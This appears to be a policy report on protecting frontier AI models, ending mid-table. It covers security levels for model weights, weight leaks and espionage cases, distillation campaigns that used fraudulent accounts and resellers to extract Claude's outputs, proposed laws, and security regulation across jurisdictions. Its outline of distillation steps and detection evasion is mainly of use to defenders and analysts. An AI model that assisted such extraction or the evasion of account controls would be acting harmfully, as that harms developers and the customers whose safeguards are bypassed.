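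Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. The new policy keeps ASL-3 and requires security to cover insiders. SL4 has become a recommendation for the whole industry.

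Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but if every developer relies on it, none will act first. Google DeepMind's framework had a similar difficulty in 2025. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It also noted that the benefit depended on other developers doing the same.

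These policies also describe what companies intend more than what they have built. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. This is better than relying on a company's word alone, but reading a report does not test the company's defenses as an attempted break-in would.

No laboratory's normal practice reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, an American non-profit, hosts a task force that wants leading laboratories to be able to put SL5 in place within about six months of deciding they need it. Its target date is 2028 or 2029. The work has to start early because buildings and chips take years to design.

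The task force's main product so far is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, still more isolated "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models, each enclave within a single building. Physical limits on an enclave's connections would prevent anyone from sending the weights out, even if every other defence failed. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though that doesn't mean they endorse it.

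The draft describes several unsolved problems. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and chip makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks. If developers train one model across several sites, the enclaves' limits would block the huge volume of data that the sites exchange. As a speculative workaround, Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted disks between buildings once a day. Isolation doesn't solve data poisoning either, because training data still has to enter the network from outside.

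Running a trained model securely is easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 site for running trained models that companies could build now with proven technology. Data passes through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction. Because the software is fixed, connections are few and hardly anyone may enter, RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is an advance on RAND's 2024 verdict, but it offers little to a company that serves millions of people and updates its models constantly.

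Common standards for less extreme protection are still being prepared. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from July, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres. NIST (2026) also held a workshop that month with sessions on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the SL5 team is now building mock data centres in coordination with leading laboratories.

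### What thieves are known to have taken

Two leaks of model weights are well documented, and both came through people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately, not through hacking. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within weeks someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND considers LLaMA one of the most capable models of its time and the Mistral model arguably another.

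The main criminal case concerns know-how. In 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. According to prosecutors, he pasted the files' contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A limit designed to stop terabytes from leaving would not have caught these uploads. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it seem he was at work. The US Justice Department charged him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

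In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual and did not tell the FBI or the public, so the breach became known only because insiders told the *Times*.

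Such thefts did not begin with AI. RAND cites the case of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who received a four-year prison sentence in 2012 for stealing trade secrets before boarding a plane to China.

None of these cases is a proven theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Skilled intruders usually remain in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of RAND's national-security interviewees said the public never hears about the vast majority of state attacks they know of. Prosecutors can try only the people they identify and catch, which favours cases against employees over those against intelligence officers abroad. Public cases therefore cannot show how often states succeed or which method they use most.

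### Why companies want government help

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that SL1 and SL2 measures for protecting methods add little burden, and that SL3 measures start to constrain daily work. Above SL3, in a race measured in months, the delay to research is probably a greater burden than the expense of physical security.

Some protections require more than money. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot search intelligence files for contact with known spies. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they consider the closest that private firms can feasibly come to government clearances, but they leave open whether this is enough for SL5. Governments could help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers, and they already have rules for building rooms that resist eavesdropping.

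Three proposals come from different political positions but largely agree on the problem. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. According to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*, IAPS has asked the White House for stronger protection of weights and more information sharing between agencies and companies. Mahmood, writing from the political right, wants the government to secure the whole AI supply chain against theft and espionage.

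Government help has drawbacks. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many researchers at American laboratories are foreign. A company that lets an intelligence service vet its staff and inspect its buildings becomes more dependent on that service. RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose agencies have a history of operations against domestic targets. Foreign customers, including those in allied countries, may worry that the arrangement exposes them to the intelligence service itself. Information about specific threats seems the easiest help to accept, since it requires the fewest changes to who can work at the company.

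### Is protection against states worth attempting?

Sceptics can point out that attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had strong reasons to invest in security. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. If a determined state will get in anyway, a company that slows its research to keep it out loses both research time and the model.

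But RAND expects even the most capable states to mount only a handful of top-priority operations. If a company reaches SL4, a state has to use one of them to try to steal its model, and give up some other target. Extra layers of security also give the company more chances to notice the attack and stop it before the file is taken. The effect on the attacker's budget is less certain, because a state that already has the tools and agents pays little to use them again.

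Delaying a theft also helps, because models become outdated quickly. Mahmood estimates that open-weight models take three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. If he is right, a spy who needs a year to extract a model ends up with something worse than what anyone can download. By the same estimate, SL5 is hard to justify for an ordinary commercial model, because it would protect a lead of only a few months while slowing the research that produced it. The case is stronger for a model that could do AI research by itself, because a thief could use it for those few months to build the next one. Thiergart and colleagues' main reason for having SL5 is to protect a laboratory that is close to building such a model.

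## Is copying a model through its answers a cyberattack?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is not a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, because the developer's own servers send out the answers. But Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude got access through false accounts and resellers. Getting access this way is deceptive, and some of it may be a crime. American officials tend to describe the copying and the deception as one offence, while Chinese officials defend the copying and say less about the deception.

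### How distillation works

Developers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. There are four steps.

1. Choose the prompts. The student's developer picks a skill, such as fixing software, and writes thousands of tasks that exercise it.
2. Collect the answers. A program sends the prompts and saves the replies. Replies that show their working are worth more, because a student that sees only the final number learns little about how to reach it.
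3. Filter. The developer throws out refusals, duplicates and mistakes. It can run code to see whether it works and check mathematics against known solutions, and it can have another model score the rest.
4. Train. The developer adjusts the student's weights until the saved answers become likely outputs.

The quantity that training reduces in the fourth step is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

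where p₁ is the probability the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gives a 90% chance adds only 0.1. A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the words it didn't choose. An outside customer usually gets only the text.

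The set of examples used to train one model on another's answers can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query.

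A developer can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. The student model is then trained to favour its own answers that score well, so it isn't limited to imitating Claude's.

Distillation transfers the skills that the prompts exercise, but not the weights or the methods that produced them, and the copy's developer still needs chips. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that foreign copies cannot match the full capabilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also wrote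 in the memorandum that the copies *appear* to match the originals at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if a copy does well on the kinds of task it learned from the original, which are often the kinds that benchmarks test, and worse on everything else.

Safeguards may not transfer either. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because refusals are among the first answers a distiller would discard. But Anthropic published no test of this claim, and the developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards.

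### What the answers cost

Suppose a company buys ten billion output tokens, or very roughly 7.5 billion English words. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its launch in September 2025, they would cost $150,000. Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model from August 2025, cost $75 per million, which would raise the bill to $750,000.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. On these numbers, the answers would cost about 3% to 13% as much as the training run.

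Both figures leave out part of the cost of a model. The bill for answers excludes the charge for prompts, resellers' fees, pay for the staff who write prompts and filter replies, and the computing needed to train the student model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the estimated cost of renting the chips for the final training run, and excludes salaries and all the earlier experiments.

The company also could not buy the answers instead of training a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens is 0.07% of that. Distillation works best late in training, on a student that can already write and reason fairly well. The distiller mostly saves the expense of discovering how to make a model good at something. The teacher's developer has already paid that expense and now has to recover it from customers.

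### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
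| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request data; timing matched the company's published product plans |

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a later, larger case. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

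Alibaba's alleged total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing, and thousands of variations on one prompt. Resellers make these patterns harder to see. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with other customers' requests, and replaced each account as soon as Anthropic banned it.

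When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which strongly suggests the company thought the answers were worth having.

Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic has not published the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Still, Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, and OpenAI made similar accusations early in 2026. The claim that large-scale distillation took place seems well supported, but the exact counts are less certain, partly because of those mixed-in requests.

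The number of exchanges also doesn't match each company's fame. DeepSeek, whose cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025, accounts for 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total in the February post. If each produced 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $2,250 at $15 per million tokens. A small number of well-chosen gradings or reasoning examples can be valuable, but so few exchanges with Claude don't explain much of DeepSeek's success.

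### What the September advisory adds

The American government made a broader accusation in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least the end of 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

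According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, through cloud providers, and through aggregators, which sell access to many models and strip data about who is asking. They also used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. Some companies also tested the replies for signs that the developer had tampered with them.

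The dates in the section on DeepSeek don't add up. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after that:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the spring
- Claude Sonnet 4, in May
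- Grok 4, in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September

On a charitable reading, the agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have been part of the campaign, because it was released after the campaign ended in mid-2025. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the names of any OpenAI product, although OpenAI sold a GPT-4o mini and a GPT-4.1 nano. The agencies do not appear to have issued a correction.

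The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it, run it and train on its outputs without a false account, so it doesn't belong in a list of extracted "restricted proprietary" capabilities. The agencies also count MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check MiniMax's own software. MiniMax had no permission to use it, but writing software with an assistant is different from training a model on the assistant's answers.

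These look like compilation errors, perhaps from merging several reports. They don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent, but they weaken the most commercially important claim, that the original R1 and V3 owed their success to American models. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" version were available in time to help train R1 and V3.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. Judging by the sums above, including what DeepSeek paid for answers would add only a little. The omission is large if the agencies mean what American companies spent building the models that supplied the answers, but no developer includes its competitors' research spending in its own accounts.

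### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The agencies say distillation is the "critical core" of these six companies' development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies want the data, but they don't show how much the data improves their models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

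Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an essay that favours sanctions against the companies, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The advisory came out later but contains no measurement that would change that conclusion.

The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the American answers. DeepSeek ran a related experiment when it released its own model, R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its scores. That copy solved 47% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition. A second copy, trained instead on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, solved 72.6%.

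So distillation can be a better way to improve a small model than letting it learn for itself. But DeepSeek used its own large model as the teacher, and a small model can catch up with a large one more easily than one leading model can catch up with another. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers similarly warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

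Distillation probably helps Chinese companies follow more quickly and cheaply, but it probably doesn't explain how several of them became good enough to follow so closely.

When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters. They are right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic itself says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The Chinese government encourages distillation in its documents as a way to bring AI into factories, but Reuters found no document that told companies to distil American models. Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026)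 points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The publishers of those models allow this, however, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

### Which laws might apply?

Press reports disagree on whether distillation is legal. CyberScoop wrote that Washington was accusing the companies of "illegally" distilling American models, while Reuters wrote that distillation is not illegal. Under American law, a developer can bring at least four kinds of claim, each covering a different part of the conduct.

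| Claim | What someone would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A customer accepted terms against training competing models, then broke them | A reseller may have accepted the terms, and a judgment is hard to enforce in China |
| Trade-secret theft | The information was valuable because it was secret, and the copier got it by improper means | Developers sell the answers to the public, and the law permits reverse engineering |
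| Copyright infringement | The copier reproduced protected expression that the developer owns | American copyright requires a human author, and developers often give customers the rights to the answers |
| Computer crime | The copier entered a computer, or part of one, without authorization | The API answers anyone with a working account |

Contract law fits the copying best, but a contract is a private matter between a company and its customer, and breaking one is not normally a crime.

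A 2020 federal appeals court decision strengthens the trade-secret claim. The court held that copying insurance quotes in bulk from a public website could count as misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could similarly argue that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does. Its case would be stronger if the copier used false identities, because the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

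The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal computer-crime statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it decided that a police officer who was entitled to use a database did not break the law by searching it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who trains a model on answers it was entitled to receive probably does not break the statute either. Someone who opens accounts under false names, or returns after a ban, has a weaker defense.

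Copyright is the least promising argument against copying a model through its answers, and an awkward one for developers, many of whom trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is contentious.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, believes existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably not enough to deal with industrial-scale model extraction by state-affiliated actors. She proposes punishing fraud and the evasion of access controls without outlawing the extraction technique itself (Maldonado 2026, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*).

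### The bill in Congress

H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a new legal category, the "model extraction attack". It was introduced on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

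As introduced, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities have carried out such attacks and which have run networks of fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president could freeze the American property of any entity the government had identified. Just Security's essay defends making the sanctions optional because the president could then use them as a bargaining tool.

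The bill defines an attack very broadly, as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The extraction can involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or simply breaking terms of service that forbid such training, which requires no deception. The bill also applies beyond China and Russia, because its "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out an attack. A university team in Paris that trained a small model on GPT's answers, using its own name and credit card, could count as an entity of concern if OpenAI's terms forbade the training.

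Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to drop the reliance on terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. She also asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, since the government would probably rely on what the developers tell it. The errors in the September advisory are a good argument for such a summary. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, and an explanation of how the government's own AI work fits the new rules.

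Others want more from Congress and the White House. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for policy that links distillation to their access to advanced chips, but American cloud companies worry about the cost of screening customers. A milder, bipartisan bill from October would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

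### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that developers detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other companies. Anthropic had described similar work in February, including software that recognises attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, and stricter checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups.

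Sharing information among developers seems the least harmful defense for customers, although it can expose data about them. It could help because distillers spread their requests over several companies so that no one company sees the whole campaign. According to the Just Security essay, American developers share little about distillation because their lawyers fear antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar worry about sharing cybersecurity information by publishing a joint statement, and the essay proposes a new one to cover distillation.

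Attempts to detect copying will also flag honest users. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for very heavy use of a subscription. A start-up on a deadline might do both. Researchers testing a model for bias and insurers summarising claims send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

When distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 49,875 honest customers' accounts, so about 69% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

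The effect on those customers depends on how the developer responds. If the developer asks for identification or slows the account down, an honest customer notices and can complain. If it quietly makes the answers worse, the customer may put a faulty calculation into a report or faulty code into a product without knowing why. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers, which would be much better if it can be done. Secretly altered answers may also be less effective against the intended targets, because the agencies themselves say the Chinese companies test replies for this kind of tampering, which most honest customers don't do.

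## What do cybersecurity laws and standards require of AI developers?

Governments give AI developers plenty of security advice but impose few binding requirements. The European Union's are the broadest, covering both the most powerful models and AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, though it has postponed the rules for sensitive uses. American federal law imposes requirements on developers mostly through Pentagon contracts. California requires the largest developers to publish a security plan and follow it. Britain relies on a voluntary code, and South Korea has a binding safety law with very small fines.

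Voluntary standards can gain legal force later. A bank can require its AI supplier to follow one by contract, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent may consider which published standards the company ignored.

### The United States: no checklists, except for suppliers

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026, imposes no duty on any company. It promises to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models" behind American leadership in AI but does not say how. It also warns against reducing cyber defence to a "costly checklist" and promises to streamline existing rules so that companies can keep pace with attackers.

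The previous strategy, from 2023, called for mandatory standards for critical infrastructure and government contractors, and for more legal liability for companies that sell insecure software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new strategy drops both ideas, along with a plan to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that all six of the strategy's pillars mirror earlier policy. Both descriptions are fair, because the government still wants to protect infrastructure, modernise its own networks and train more specialists, but no longer proposes to compel private companies to do much. Goodwin, another law firm, cautions that companies still have to manage security risk in practice, because investors, customers and other regulators expect it.

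Three months before the strategy came out, President Trump signed the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which does impose requirements on some companies. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets American defence policy, and the 2026 edition has two sections on securing AI.

The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), binds only the Department of Defense. It gave the department 180 days to write a policy for securing all its AI against threats such as tampered model files, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and "model extraction", which includes distillation. It also ordered a review, due by 31 August 2026, of how well the department's existing practices work and of the risks from AI software that its staff use without permission.

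U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must write a security framework and change its procurement rules to make these contractors follow it. The framework covers a system's weights, source code, training data and methods, and the software used to test it. For the most capable systems, contractors will have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence and military command. Of the laws discussed here, this one deals most directly with attackers as capable as a foreign state.

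However, the section applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires. A laboratory's newest unreleased model, which may be the one a foreign state most wants, isn't covered until the Pentagon buys it. A company might find it easier to protect all its models the same way, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon's buying power could make the framework an industry standard. Whether this happens depends on how strict the framework is. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and a developer can decline the contract.

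Congress also set no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules, only for a progress report in June 2026. Crowell & Moring compare this with the Pentagon's general cybersecurity scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would be finalised in about 2031.

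Most other federal documents are advice. NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its large catalogue of security measures, mandatory for federal agencies, to particular kinds of systems. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays, which are voluntary for private developers. They cover using generative models, fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An overlay could, for example, turn the general rule that accounts should have no more access than they need into specific guidance on which files an agent may open.

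The defence act also orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that handles AI standards, lacked a firm legal basis in mid-2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the center into law.

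### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they prevent outsiders and their own staff from tampering with or taking unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although the public can see what they promise.

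Illinois enacted a similar law in July, and its first requirements take effect in January 2027 (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

The FRONTIER Act would replace these state rules with a federal one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California and divides developers by size:

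- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a framework that covers securing its nonpublic weights, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess continually whether its protections are good enough.

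Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, within 180 days of the bill becoming law. An auditor could then identify a developer whose framework did not meet those requirements, as well as one that did not follow its framework. The auditor could not have any financial interest in the developer apart from the audit fee.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The sponsors want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as one of them put it in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. A single standard would save developers money, but if federal officials enforced it weakly, states could not fall back on their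 own laws. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue developers under the federal rules.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the NSA test powerful models before release for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons. It has less to do with securing AI than its name suggests. Gottheimer had earlier called the White House's voluntary arrangement for reviewing models, set up by Executive Order 14409 in June, a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He and Lawler also have a bill to help businesses and agencies find unauthorised AI agents in their networks (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

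Cybersecurity Dive reports that another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the security of model weights. The audit would be cheaper than a licensing system, and it would provide an outsider's account of how well developers protect their models, which public debate now lacks.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

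### The European Union: duties first, details later

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main security duties, one for AI in sensitive uses and one for very powerful models.

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Few laws name specific attacks this precisely. The list doesn't include prompt injection, but the general duty to resist manipulation seems broad enough to cover it.

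This duty was due to start in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The main reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain what Article 15 means in practice. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, each company must decide for itself what "appropriate" security is and defend that decision to a regulator. The delay is therefore reasonable, but it leaves recruiters' and lenders' systems without a dedicated AI security duty for another 16 months.

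Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

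An accompanying code of practice published in July 2025 explains what "adequate" could mean. Signing is optional, but developers that do not sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show the Commission how they do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers almost any software or connected device on the EU market, whether or not it uses AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they will also have to design their products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period. The law covers an AI assistant sold as an app, but mostly not a model that people reach only through a website. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security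 requirements generally counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Britain and South Korea

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, with different tasks for developers, organisations that run AI systems, and those that control the data. Under the code, developers should, for example, keep an inventory of their models and data, limit how outsiders can use an API to copy a model, and delete old weights securely. Much of the code is phrased as requirements, using the word "shall", but following it is voluntary.

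Britain then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation with members around the world. ETSI turned it into a technical specification and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies across Europe must adopt the standard, but companies can choose whether to follow it. A hospital in Spain and a bank in Britain can now use the same standard in their contracts. Europe therefore had an AI security standard based on British work before the EU had finished its own. However, EN 304 223 is separate from the standards the Commission ordered for the AI Act, so following it does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15.

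South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding, but its enforcement provisions are mild. Developers of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents. The act doesn't separately require them to protect weights. If a developer falls short, the science ministry can order it to improve, and the developer is fined only if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This mild enforcement is consistent with the rest of the act, much of which is about promoting Korea's AI industry. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines at all.

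| Instrument | Who must comply | What they must secure | Maximum penalty |
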